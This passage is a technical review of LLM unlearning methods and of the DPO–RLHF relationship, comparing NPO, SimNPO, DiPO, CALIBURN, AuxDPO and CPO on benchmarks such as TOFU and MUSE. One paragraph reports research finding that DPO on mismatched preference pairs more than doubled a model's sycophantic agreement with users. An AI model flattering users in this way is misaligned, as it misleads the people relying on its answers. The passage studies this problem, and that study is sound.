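SimNPO's lead over NPO on the 5% task is hardly meaningful, since both pass the forgetting test comfortably and their utility differs by 0.01. The 10% task is better evidence, mainly because SimNPO matched the utility of the model before unlearning and gave retained answers a probability of 0.76, compared with 0.46 for NPO. Its lead in forget quality is less certain, since NPO with a retain loss also reached 0.45 in the rerun by *Distribution Preference Optimization*.

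SimNPO also resisted relearning better than NPO when the team fine-tuned the models on a fifth of the forgotten answers for three epochs. NPO was especially weak when that fifth contained the shortest answers, which fits the team's view that NPO forgets short answers less well.

A cleaner test replaced text with sequences of numbers generated by Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The retained chains moved mostly among states 1 to 3, one forgotten group among 4 to 6, and another among 7 to 9. A small GPT-2 model was trained on all three groups and then given 50 updates to forget the last two. Because the true transition probabilities were known, the KL divergence between them and the model's predictions directly measured both forgetting and damage to the retained group.

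In one version, the second forgotten group had sequences of 5 steps and everything else had 20. To forget the short sequences as thoroughly as the retrained model, NPO had to damage the retained chains more than SimNPO did. In the other version, all sequences had 20 steps, but the model had never seen the second forgotten group. For the same amount of damage, NPO left a larger gap between the two forgotten groups than SimNPO did. The team tuned β for both methods, so these results support the claim that NPO distributes unlearning poorly across the forgotten data. At least in the first version, though, the difference could come from NPO's use of a reference model or from SimNPO's division by length.

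### MUSE

TOFU's facts come from short answers about invented people. *MUSE* (2024) is a benchmark with much longer texts, in which a model has to forget either the Harry Potter books or a collection of BBC news articles. Most papers report four of its measures:

- Verbatim memorisation. The model gets the opening of a passage from the forget set and continues it. As *GUARD* (2025) sets out, the score is the overlap between this continuation and the real one, measured by ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest run of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.
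- Knowledge memorisation on the forget set. The model answers questions about the texts, which can reveal facts that it no longer recites.
- Knowledge memorisation on the retain set, where a high score is good.
- Privacy leakage, which tests whether an outsider could tell that the model was trained on the forgotten texts.

Privacy leakage starts from a membership inference attack that looks at the least likely tokens in a passage. Let AUC be the chance that a forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a passage it has never seen. The score is then

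100 · (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model

A score of zero is ideal. A large negative score means the forgotten texts still look familiar to the model. A large positive score means they look less familiar than text the model has never seen, which also makes them identifiable. If the retrained model's AUC is about 0.5, the score can range from −100 to about 100.

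*EvoMU* (2026) warns that this attack can vary a lot with the sample of texts, so small differences in privacy leakage mean little.

On the news articles, *Simplicity Prevails* reports these scores:

| Model | Verbatim | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage | Knowledge, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.3 | 62.9 | −98.7 | 54.3 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
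| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |

SimNPO did better on every measure but was still far from the retrained model. Both methods suppressed the exact wording far more than retraining would, while leaving many of the facts in place.

SimNPO's advantage over NPO on the Harry Potter books was that it retained more knowledge. Its knowledge score on the retain set was 48.3, compared with 23.7 for NPO and 74.5 for the retrained model. SimNPO's privacy leakage was −19.8.

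*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) reran the comparison and found a similar result on the books but a different one on the news articles. With a retain loss, SimNPO scored 52.7 on retained knowledge about the books and NPO scored 10.6. On the news articles, SimNPO's privacy leakage was −97.2, so the model had hardly forgotten them. SimNPO thus unlearned far too much in one paper and almost nothing in the other on the same benchmark, which suggests that its result depends heavily on tuning.

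SimNPO is still a standard baseline. *GROM* (2026) introduces a method that works without gradient training and reports an overall score of 55.9 on the news articles, compared with 49.8 for SimNPO. NPO's privacy leakage was again above 100.

Unlearning still reduced general knowledge when the reference model was removed. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, NPO and SimNPO both cut accuracy on biology questions from 65% to 26%, about the level of guessing. But accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell from 59% to 44% with NPO and 48% with SimNPO. RMU, which alters the model's internal activations in three layers, reduced biology accuracy only to 32% but kept MMLU accuracy at 57%. The SimNPO paper acknowledges that both losses still work by driving the model away from its starting point.

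### The case for keeping a reference

SimNPO drops the reference model, so it no longer accounts for how likely each answer was before unlearning. An answer can be likely without having been memorised. In "She was born in Paris, France", for example, almost any model would predict "France" after "Paris". SimNPO gives an answer full of such words a large weight, even if a model retrained without the forget data would assign it the same probability. NPO at least compares each answer's current probability with its probability under the reference model, so the weight shrinks once the answer has become much less likely than before.

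The reference model is even more useful for text the model should remember, because there the original behaviour is the right target. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) removes private facts from models that handle images and text. It uses a frozen copy of the original model only on retained examples, training the new model's attention values (the content that its attention layers pass on) to match the copy's. Without this matching, unlearning damaged retained knowledge substantially more.

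Papers differ on which model NPO uses as its reference. Zhang and colleagues use the model before forgetting, and *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the reference as trained on the entire dataset. But *MMUnlearner* (2025) describes it as an "oracle model" fine-tuned only on the retain set, as do Goh and colleagues. Goh and colleagues also report that NPO took 17,817 seconds to train, compared with 10,961 for gradient difference, and attribute much of the extra time to preprocessing. Copying the original model requires no such step, so they may have trained a separate reference.

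Using the retrained model as the reference would be a different method, in which the log ratio measures how far each answer still is from its target. In the earlier example, the memorised answer would start with a log ratio of 29 and a weight of 1.90 at β = 0.1, while the barely known answer would start at 0 with a weight of 1. This partly fixes the bias, because the memorised answer would get more weight.

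Using the retrained model as the reference doesn't make it the end point of training. The NPO loss keeps falling as the log ratio drops below zero, and when an answer's probability matches the reference model's, its gradient weight is still 1, the same as in gradient ascent. A developer would have to stop there or switch to a loss with its minimum at a log ratio of zero. More importantly, a developer who has a model trained only on the retained data has no need to unlearn anything, so we can learn little from this version about NPO as people could use it in practice.

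### Comparing distributions instead of answers

*Distribution Preference Optimization* (DiPO, October 2025) keeps the reference model but restores the preferred side of the comparison, which NPO removed. Writing a better answer is hard because there are so many possible answers, but at each position the model chooses from a fixed vocabulary. DiPO therefore defines preferences over next-token distributions instead of whole answers.

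DiPO builds two distributions from the model's own logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. At each position, it takes the highest few percent of the logits, multiplies them by a constant α, and either adds the result to the original logits or subtracts it. Adding gives π_m, which puts more probability on what the model has memorised, and subtracting gives π_f, which favours the alternatives.

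Suppose the next token is A, B or C, with logits of 2, 1.49 and 1.08, so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If DiPO selects only A and α is 0.5, A's logit becomes 3 in π_m and 1 in π_f. The probabilities are then about (0.73, 0.16, 0.11) in π_m and (0.27, 0.44, 0.29) in π_f. On the forget set, π_f is the preferred distribution π_w and π_m is the rejected one π_l. Unlike NPO, DiPO therefore specifies where A's lost probability should go, dividing it between B and C in their existing 3:2 ratio. On the retain set, π_m is preferred and π_f is rejected.

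The published loss contains four KL divergences, but most of their terms cancel. What remains inside the sigmoid is

β · Σ (π_w(z) − π_l(z)) · log [π_θ(z) / π_ref(z)]

where the sum runs over every token z in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. This is the DPO loss with an average log ratio under each distribution in place of the log ratio of a single response.

On TOFU's 10% task, DiPO reached a forget quality of 0.86 and a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.45 and 0.55 for NPO with a retain loss. It also stayed near its peak in the second half of training, so the stopping point mattered less. The result depends on applying DiPO's loss to both the forget and retain sets. When the researchers combined its forget loss with ordinary training on the retain set, forget quality dropped to 0.00003.

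DiPO's results on the MUSE news articles are more mixed. The model's score on knowledge it should retain fell only from 54.3 to 51.5, compared with 40.5 for NPO. But it scored 53.2 on knowledge it should have forgotten, compared with 33.1 for the retrained model, so most of the facts remained. Its privacy leakage was 98.1, which means the texts were still easy to identify as forgotten.

### Forgetting only some of the words

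Many words in an answer are general ones that the model needs elsewhere, so in June 2025 Zhou and colleagues proposed separating them from the "unwanted words", such as a birthplace. For TOFU, they used ChatGPT to pick out the unwanted words. The MUSE books were too long for that, so they used a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict each word from its context, and counted the words it predicted correctly as general.

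On TOFU's 5% task, NPO lowered Zhou and colleagues' utility score from 0.76 to 0.11, and applying it only to unwanted words still lowered the score by 74%. The general words also became less likely, even though the training loss no longer included them. Zhou and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on the general words, which slowed the decline in utility considerably.

They also replaced the log ratio. A token's probability can fall because its own logit falls or because the logits of other tokens rise, and rising logits elsewhere can disturb the rest of the model. Their loss for unwanted words uses the logits directly:

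loss = −(2/β) · log σ( β · average of (z_ref − z_θ) )

Here z_ref and z_θ are the logits of an unwanted word under the reference model and the model being trained. The loss has the same form as NPO's, but uses the change in logit instead of the change in log probability. In theory, this loss can improve without any forgetting, because lowering every logit by the same amount reduces it but leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

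The combined method worked well on TOFU. With Llama-2-7B, forget quality exceeded 0.9 on all three tasks, and the model kept about 70% utility on the hardest. On the MUSE news articles with a retain loss, its privacy leakage was −6.1, compared with 109.6 for NPO. Yet it scored 54.7 on the knowledge it was meant to forget, higher than NPO's 45.0 and not far below the original model's 63.7, so a model can evidently have a privacy score near zero and still remember many of the facts.

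### Using the model's own confidence as the reference

In February 2026, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, replaced the frozen reference with a quantity that changes during training. For each token, they divide its probability p by 1 − p, the probability that the model gives to all other tokens together. The loss for one token is

log( 1 + [p / (1 − p̂)]^β )

where p̂ has the same value as p, but the training program treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The loss for an answer is the average over its tokens. The resulting weight on gradient ascent is

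β · p^β / ( p^β + (1 − p)^β )

At β = 1, this weight is p. Since p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, the method then lowers the token's probability rather than its logarithm. With larger values of β, the weight rises more steeply around p = 0.5. At β = 2, a token with a probability of 0.95 gets nearly the full weight, one at 0.5 gets half, and one at 0.2 gets about 6%. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the model still predicts confidently.

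The most relevant experiment kept the token-by-token loss but put the fixed reference back. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget Harry Potter using only 132 questions and answers:

| Version | Harry Potter knowledge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Full method | 0.7 | 59.1 |
| With a fixed reference | 21.2 | 60.2 |
| Without the token-by-token loss | 35.0 | 60.3 |

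This is more direct evidence against a fixed reference than the SimNPO comparisons, because the two losses normalise for length in the same way. One possible confound is that the same β has very different effects in the two versions. At β = 4, in the middle of the range that Yang and colleagues tested, the weight with a fixed reference drops to about 4% of its starting value once a token's probability has fallen to 37% of its initial value. If they didn't retune β for the fixed reference, that version may simply have stopped too early.

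In the other tests, CALIBURN removed knowledge more selectively than SimNPO. After training on the raw text of the books without any retain data, it scored 2.3 on Harry Potter knowledge and 52.2 on MMLU, compared with 6.9 and 51.8 for SimNPO and 25.2 and 54.8 for NPO. On WMDP's biology questions, CALIBURN and SimNPO reduced accuracy to similar levels, 28% and 27%, but CALIBURN kept MMLU at 51% and SimNPO at 47%. NPO left biology accuracy at 63%, but in the SimNPO paper it reduced accuracy to 26% with the same base model, so its performance as a baseline depends on who tunes it.

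CALIBURN did worse on TOFU, where the goal is to match the retrained model. With Phi-1.5 and a retain loss, it passed the forget-quality test on the 1% task but failed on the 5% and 10% tasks. On the 5% task, utility also fell from 0.52 to 0.42. CALIBURN's weight depends only on the model's current confidence, which doesn't show how confident a retrained model would be.

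## When DPO and RLHF give different models

In unlearning, the reference model is a convenience that researchers can replace, but in DPO it is part of the claim that minimising the loss gives the same policy as RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues proved this claim under the assumptions that the policy can be any distribution and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers examined what happens when these assumptions fail and how much the result depends on the source of the preference pairs.

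### A policy that cannot express the true reward

Changing one parameter of a real network changes the probabilities of many responses. The network therefore can't produce every distribution, and its log ratios can't match every reward. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) works out which model DPO produces in that case.

With unlimited data, the average DPO loss on a pair is a constant plus the KL divergence between the true preference probability and the one the implicit rewards predict. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising

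Σ n(y,y′) · KL( P_true(y preferred to y′) || P_θ(y preferred to y′) )

where n(y,y′) is the number of times the data compare y with y′. If some policy expresses the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the most frequent pairs have the most influence. DPO in effect projects the true reward onto the rewards the network can express, and the projection depends on the make-up of the dataset.

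The example has one prompt and three responses, labelled D, E and F here, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference is the policy at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of 1/3. Raising θ makes D more likely and E less likely, so the policy can't favour both over F.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between D and F. D's reward is higher by 1, and the difference between the two log ratios is θ, so the loss is lowest when βθ = 1. With β = 10, θ is 0.1. This raises D's probability but lowers that of E, the best response, because one parameter controls both. The average reward falls from 2 to about 1.968.

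RLHF with the true reward takes all three responses into account. Near the reference, the average reward is about 2 − θ/3 and the KL penalty is about βθ²/3. The reward minus the penalty is highest at θ = −1/(2β), or −0.05, which moves probability towards E. The same calculation for other datasets gives this:

| Policy | θ | D | E | F | Average reward | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
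| Reference | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, only D against F | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, only E against F | −0.2 | 0.269 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | −0.043 | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 2.014 | 2.008 |
| RLHF | −0.05 | 0.317 | 0.350 | 0.333 | 2.017 | 2.009 |

With balanced data, DPO almost matches RLHF. θ turns positive only when comparisons of D with F are at least about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds. With only E and F in the data, DPO moves in the right direction but four times as far as it should. RLHF can't do worse than the reference model when its reward is accurate, because leaving the reference model unchanged incurs no penalty.

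The example assumes unlimited data and an exactly minimised loss, and the reference model gives every response a substantial probability. The failure therefore can't be due to scarce data, a poor optimiser or missing coverage. The failure also goes further than likelihood displacement, because the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it.

Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference. Developers use much smaller values, but in this example a smaller β makes the mistake worse. At β = 0.1, comparisons of D with F push θ to 10. The DPO policy then nearly always answers D, which has a reward of 2, while an RLHF policy would nearly always answer E, which has a reward of 3.

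It is less clear how much this matters for language models. A network with billions of parameters can usually fit the tens of thousands of pairs in a preference dataset, so the conflict between pairs may be mild. The comparison also favors RLHF by assuming a perfect reward model, although reward models are networks with limits too.

### AuxDPO

The remedy from Gopalan and colleagues, AuxDPO, gives every response in the data an extra adjustable number δ:

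loss = −log σ( r̂_θ(x,y_w) − r̂_θ(x,y_l) + δ_w − δ_l ) + λ · ‖ average of δ · ∇log π_ref(y|x) ‖²

The δ terms absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a penalty they could absorb all of it, and the policy would learn nothing, so the second term, with weight λ, penalises any δ that would change RLHF's best policy. Near the reference, that policy depends on the reward only through the average of r(x,y) · ∇log π_ref(y|x), which is the gradient of the average reward. If this average is zero with δ in place of r, adding δ to the reward leaves RLHF's best policy unchanged.

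In the example, ∇log π_ref is 1 for D, −1 for E and 0 for F, so δ must be equal for D and E but can have any value for F. The rewards (2, 3, 1) are therefore the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (2.5, 2.5, 1), which δ can represent. The first part requires βθ = −0.5, so θ is −0.05, as in RLHF. The number of comparisons of each kind no longer matters, as long as the data include at least two of the three kinds.

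When a network has far more parameters than the data have responses, the gradients normally point in independent directions, and only δ = 0 makes their average zero. AuxDPO would then be ordinary DPO. In the practical version for large models, Gopalan and colleagues apply the penalty to one batch at a time and keep δ away from zero, so their proof that AuxDPO reaches RLHF's policy doesn't cover that version.

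The results are still good. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on either UltraFeedback's chat preferences or pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions. DPOP is a DPO variant that penalises drops in the chosen response's probability.

| Training data | Before | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
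| MMLU-Pro pairs | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

Training on chat data with DPO lowered accuracy on history questions from 38.1% to 32.6%, while training with AuxDPO raised it to 47.4%. AuxDPO's gain is surprisingly large for a knowledge test after training on chat data, and some of it may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

The team also measured how often three models scored the better of two answers higher. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, though IPO beat AuxDPO when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on chat data and tested on MMLU-Pro. AuxDPO was clearly ahead of DPO when the team trained only the last layer or a small adapter. This fits the theory, because a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards. None of these experiments included RLHF, so they support AuxDPO as an improvement on DPO but don't show that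 it gets closer to RLHF's policy.

### Does the equivalence depend on the reference?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, blame the reference model instead of the network's limits. Write d(π) for the log probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under a policy π, and Δr for the difference between their true rewards. From the formula for the best policy,

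d(π*) = d(π_ref) + Δr/β

RLHF's best policy therefore makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one only if

d(π_ref) > −Δr/β

If the reference disfavours the chosen response more strongly than this, the reward can't offset that preference. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when the condition holds for every pair in the data. They found that 45.5% of the pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1.

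The condition correctly predicts which response RLHF's policy ranks first, but it doesn't determine whether DPO finds the same policy. The identity that replaces rewards with log ratios holds for any reference with nonzero probabilities, as Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix. The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows this at β = 5. With C preferred to A, d(π_ref) is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, and C's higher reward adds only 0.4, so the condition fails and RLHF's best policy still ranks A above C. But DPO reaches the same policy if 88% of the labels favour C, as Bradley–Terry predicts, because its loss is lowest when the two log ratios differ by 0.4.

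Their proof that the methods diverge starts from RLHF's best policy and makes the chosen response slightly more likely relative to the rejected one. This lowers the DPO loss, so RLHF's policy can't minimise it. The argument assumes that every label favours the chosen response, but it also works when the condition holds. Azar and colleagues had already shown that unanimous labels give DPO an infinite optimum, whatever the reference policy. The other half of the proof, which assumes the condition, uses labels that follow Bradley–Terry, with each response winning sometimes. The result therefore comes from the two halves assuming different data.

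Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO can get stuck because its gradient is small when the reference strongly disfavours the chosen response. The gradient weight is σ(−β[d(π_θ) − d(π_ref)]), which is 1/2 before the first update for every reference. But it can become small before the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the weight when the two are equally likely is 0.018 if d(π_ref) = −40 and 0.38 if d(π_ref) = −5. So a poor reference does make the order harder to reverse in a run of normal length.

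Neither DPO nor RLHF guarantees that the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one. Meng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured this gap between implicit reward and probability in 2024.

The 45.5% figure may also be too high. The average value of Δr/β was only 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, people would then pick the chosen response just 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on the wrong scale for this formula. The reference's log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 47, probably partly because the responses differed in length. The figure therefore mostly counts pairs in which the reference already gave the rejected response a higher probability. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, a more realistic reward difference of 1 would lower the figure to about 37%, which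 is still a large share.

### The constrained remedy

To put the chosen response ahead, Yang and colleagues add γ times the average of d(π) over the preference pairs to the RLHF objective. They call the resulting method constrained preference optimization (CPO). Its loss subtracts a margin m from the usual difference in implicit rewards:

loss = −log σ( β[d(π_θ) − d(π_ref)] − m )

m = γ · ( 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) )

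The margin raises d at the optimum by m/β, so a large enough γ puts the chosen response first in every pair. This changes the objective to reward the desired ordering directly, rather than restoring the equivalence with RLHF.

The margin is also impractical if π_ref is the probability of a whole response, because a response with a log probability of −124 would contribute about 10⁵⁴ to the bracket. The experiments used γ = 0.25, so they presumably used rescaled probabilities, perhaps averaged over tokens.

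A second version requires d(π) to be at least γ for every pair. For pairs in which the reference falls far short of that, the margin is close to β[γ − d(π_ref)]. The reference then cancels, which leaves

loss ≈ −log σ( β[d(π_θ) − γ] )

This is nearly SimPO's loss without the division by length, so for the difficult pairs, the fix for a bad reference model is effectively to drop it. The team has not yet tested this version.

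When used to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO did slightly better than SimPO and DPO. On length-corrected AlpacaEval 2, CPO scored 26.6, SimPO 25.9 and DPO 25.1. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, they scored 32.6, 30.0 and 28.9 respectively, with 90% confidence intervals of roughly two points either way.

A test with deliberately bad references is more convincing. The team first fine-tuned the model on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. DPO scored between 15 and 18 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and CPO scored between 24 and 28.

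But another comparison casts doubt on the explanation. The team ran DPO with every negative d(π_ref) set to zero, removing the feature they blame for DPO's failures. With the same judge, this model scored 23.9 and CPO scored 34.0. CPO's margin must therefore help for some further reason, perhaps because it keeps the gradient weights high for longer.

### Where the pairs come from

If a policy can express any distribution and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, one set of rewards fits every pair, and DPO's optimum doesn't depend on how often each pair appears. Gopalan and colleagues dropped the first assumption. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, drop the second. They mainly study IPO, because its optimum has a simple formula:

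log ratio of y = (chance that y beats a response drawn from μ) / β + constant

Here μ is the distribution that the dataset's responses are sampled from. A response gains probability by being preferred to whichever other responses the dataset contains.

Suppose people prefer response G to H 60% of the time, G to J 60% of the time, and H to J 95% of the time. G beats both of the others, but if the three are equally common in the data, H wins 62% of its comparisons and G only 57% (counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win), so H gains more probability. If J makes up 10% of the data and G and H 45% each, G wins 56% of its comparisons and H 50%. When bad responses are common in the data, the response that beats them most often can therefore gain more probability than the one people like best.

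Chen and colleagues prove that no single sampling distribution puts such an overall winner first for every set of preferences that has one, although for each such set there is a distribution that does. IPO gets the order right with any sampling distribution if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, or if they grow steadily stronger with distance in the ranking.

Sampling matters more when developers train in rounds, with the latest model writing the next batch of responses and sometimes serving as the next reference. Let λ be the share of responses that come from the current model, and let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the reference follows it. Chen and colleagues consider three responses that form a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors, where each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a. Training then oscillates instead of settling if

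α² + a²λ²/(3β²) > 1

With 70% wins (a = 0.2), λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the second term alone is 1.33, so training oscillates even with a fixed reference. At β = 0.5, it oscillates only if α is above about 0.97.

When preferences are consistent, the risk is instead that the policy collapses onto one response. If the reference is always the current model (α = 1), the top response gains probability each round until it has all of it. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still become very concentrated. Similar behaviour can be derived for DPO.

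They checked these predictions by simulating 3,000 rounds on tables of preferences among four responses, built from human quality scores. They found cycles in 118 tables and a consistent ranking in 4,924. This may overstate how common cycles are, because they picked a quality criterion at random for each comparison. The simulations also updated the probabilities directly, without a language model.

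A model can also learn unintended behavior from the way its preference pairs were made. For 125,000 of the pairs in Olmo 3's DPO stage, the developers took every chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and later reinforcement learning didn't remove it. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

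### Fixed data against fresh data

Unlike ordinary DPO, RLHF has the policy generate new responses throughout training. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) isolated this difference in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote them. The offline version used the starting model throughout, while the online version updated the copy after every training step.

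They also ran group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method derived from PPO and now common in reinforcement learning. It samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average.

One task was mathematics, where software checked the final answers and each DPO pair contained a correct and an incorrect solution. The other was answering ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the responses and DPO paired the best with the worst. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests, followed by the chat scores with GPT-4 as the judge.

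| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new copy every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2 | 59.1 |

DPO with fresh responses did about as well as GRPO, while offline DPO did much worse. Whether GRPO or DPO with fresh responses ranked higher depended on the judge. With GPT-4o as the judge, GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4. In mathematics, DPO reached 58.9% on Math500 even when the copy of the model that writes responses was updated only every 100 steps. Less frequent updates are useful in practice because the model can write many responses in parallel without waiting for every training step.

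The experiment used only one model, but it suggests that offline DPO trails reinforcement learning mainly because of stale data, not the DPO loss. The offline pairs came from the starting model, so even a model's own responses can become out of date as training moves the policy away from them.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) offers another explanation for why DPO in rounds works well. Such training normally adds a separate preference model to label the new responses, and Zhang found in controlled experiments that this model is a key factor. Zhang's offline method, DP3O, first trains a preference model and then uses its knowledge to train the policy. It performed about as well as DPO in rounds and took about 42% less training time. A preference model can't account for the whole difference, though, because Lanchantin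 and colleagues labelled their offline and online chat pairs with the same reward model.

Fresh responses also help to preserve behaviour that the pairs don't test. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a model that turns requests about sound into equaliser settings in a strict format. Offline DPO with a small β often broke the format, while GRPO preserved it in every test, even without a KL penalty. GRPO had some advantage in this comparison because its reward included a penalty for format errors. But offline DPO couldn't use such a penalty, because the model doesn't generate responses during training.

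### DPO in recent training recipes

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 mostly describe DPO as one stage in a longer process. Lambert notes that after supervised fine-tuning, SmolLM 3, released in July 2025, and Olmo 3 were trained with DPO on responses with written-out reasoning. Nemotron 3 was also trained with the classifier loss that Jung and colleagues studied. For LFM2, in November 2025, Liquid AI used partly refreshed data and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check.

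LFM2 used length-normalised DPO, which corrects for length as SimPO does but keeps the reference model. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) also used length-normalised DPO, for one offline epoch after the model was trained to imitate a teacher's token probabilities. Further fine-tuning, checkpoint averaging and reinforcement learning also went into the final model.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model family with a 70-billion-parameter version, tests offline, length-normalised and online DPO and compares ways of combining offline with online training. It also varies the learning rate, β and the batch size, so DPO still requires a good deal of tuning.

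OpenAI also offers DPO as a service for customising its models. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used this service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs for three epochs.

Lambert observes that DPO rarely comes up in discussions of the most capable models. He thinks it works best in training recipes, such as Olmo's, that rely heavily on imitating several teacher models, and may add less where the training data are more uniform.

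## What models trained with NPO do instead of the forgotten answer

The NPO loss lowers the probability of unwanted answers but doesn't train the model to give any particular answer in their place, so it only indirectly affects what the model outputs when asked about a forgotten fact.

### Where the lost probability goes

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) analyzes a single update against one response when each response has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With step size η, the update lowers the unwanted response's score by η times one minus its probability. It raises every other response's score by η times that response's probability, so the most likely alternative's score rises the most.

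The table shows an example with four possible responses and a step size of 1. It gives the result of one update against A, the most likely response, and separately of one against D, the least likely.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After an update against A | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| After an update against D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

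In the first case, all three alternatives gain probability, and B gains the most. In the second, D has only 0.01 to lose, so most of the 0.10 that A gains comes from B and C. Neither was labelled as bad, but both lose probability because A's score rises much more than theirs.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that the unwanted response always loses probability and that the most likely of the others always gains. They also describe three tendencies: likely responses usually gain and unlikely ones lose, the effect is stronger when the model already concentrates its probability on a few responses, and it is strongest when the unwanted response was already unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduced the redistribution in a simple multiclass logistic regression, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to language models. The squeezing effect is also a possible explanation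 for likelihood displacement in DPO, where every response that Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely.

A memorised answer starts out like A in the example and ends up like D as the model forgets it. Early updates spread its probability over the alternatives, and later ones concentrate probability on a single favourite. NPO's fading weight makes the later updates smaller. But with a single forgotten example and small steps of plain gradient descent, the weight doesn't change the direction of the updates, so the model passes through the same distributions as under gradient ascent, only more slowly.

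In a real network, changing one response's score also changes the scores of similar responses, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this makes the effect more complicated in practice, so we have to measure where the probability ends up.

### The same facts in other words

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested NPO on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B. One question asks which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. Before unlearning, the model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20. By both measures the model had forgotten the answer, but it still gave the same fact in different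 words.

One example proves little, because a model that had never read about this author might also guess English. The comparison with the retrained model is better evidence. Li and colleagues sampled varied answers from the original model, sorted them into likely, middling and unlikely groups, and had another language model rate how close each was in meaning to the answer to be forgotten. The likely group was closest, and the NPO model's answers scored only slightly below it and considerably above the retrained model's.

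They also tracked the probabilities of the three groups during training. The likely paraphrases gained probability at first under both gradient ascent and NPO. Gradient ascent then damaged the model so badly that it answered a question about another author's parents by repeating "always". Under NPO, the likely paraphrases kept their probability. NPO's stability therefore has a drawback here, since a model that stays fluent can also keep stating the fact in different words.

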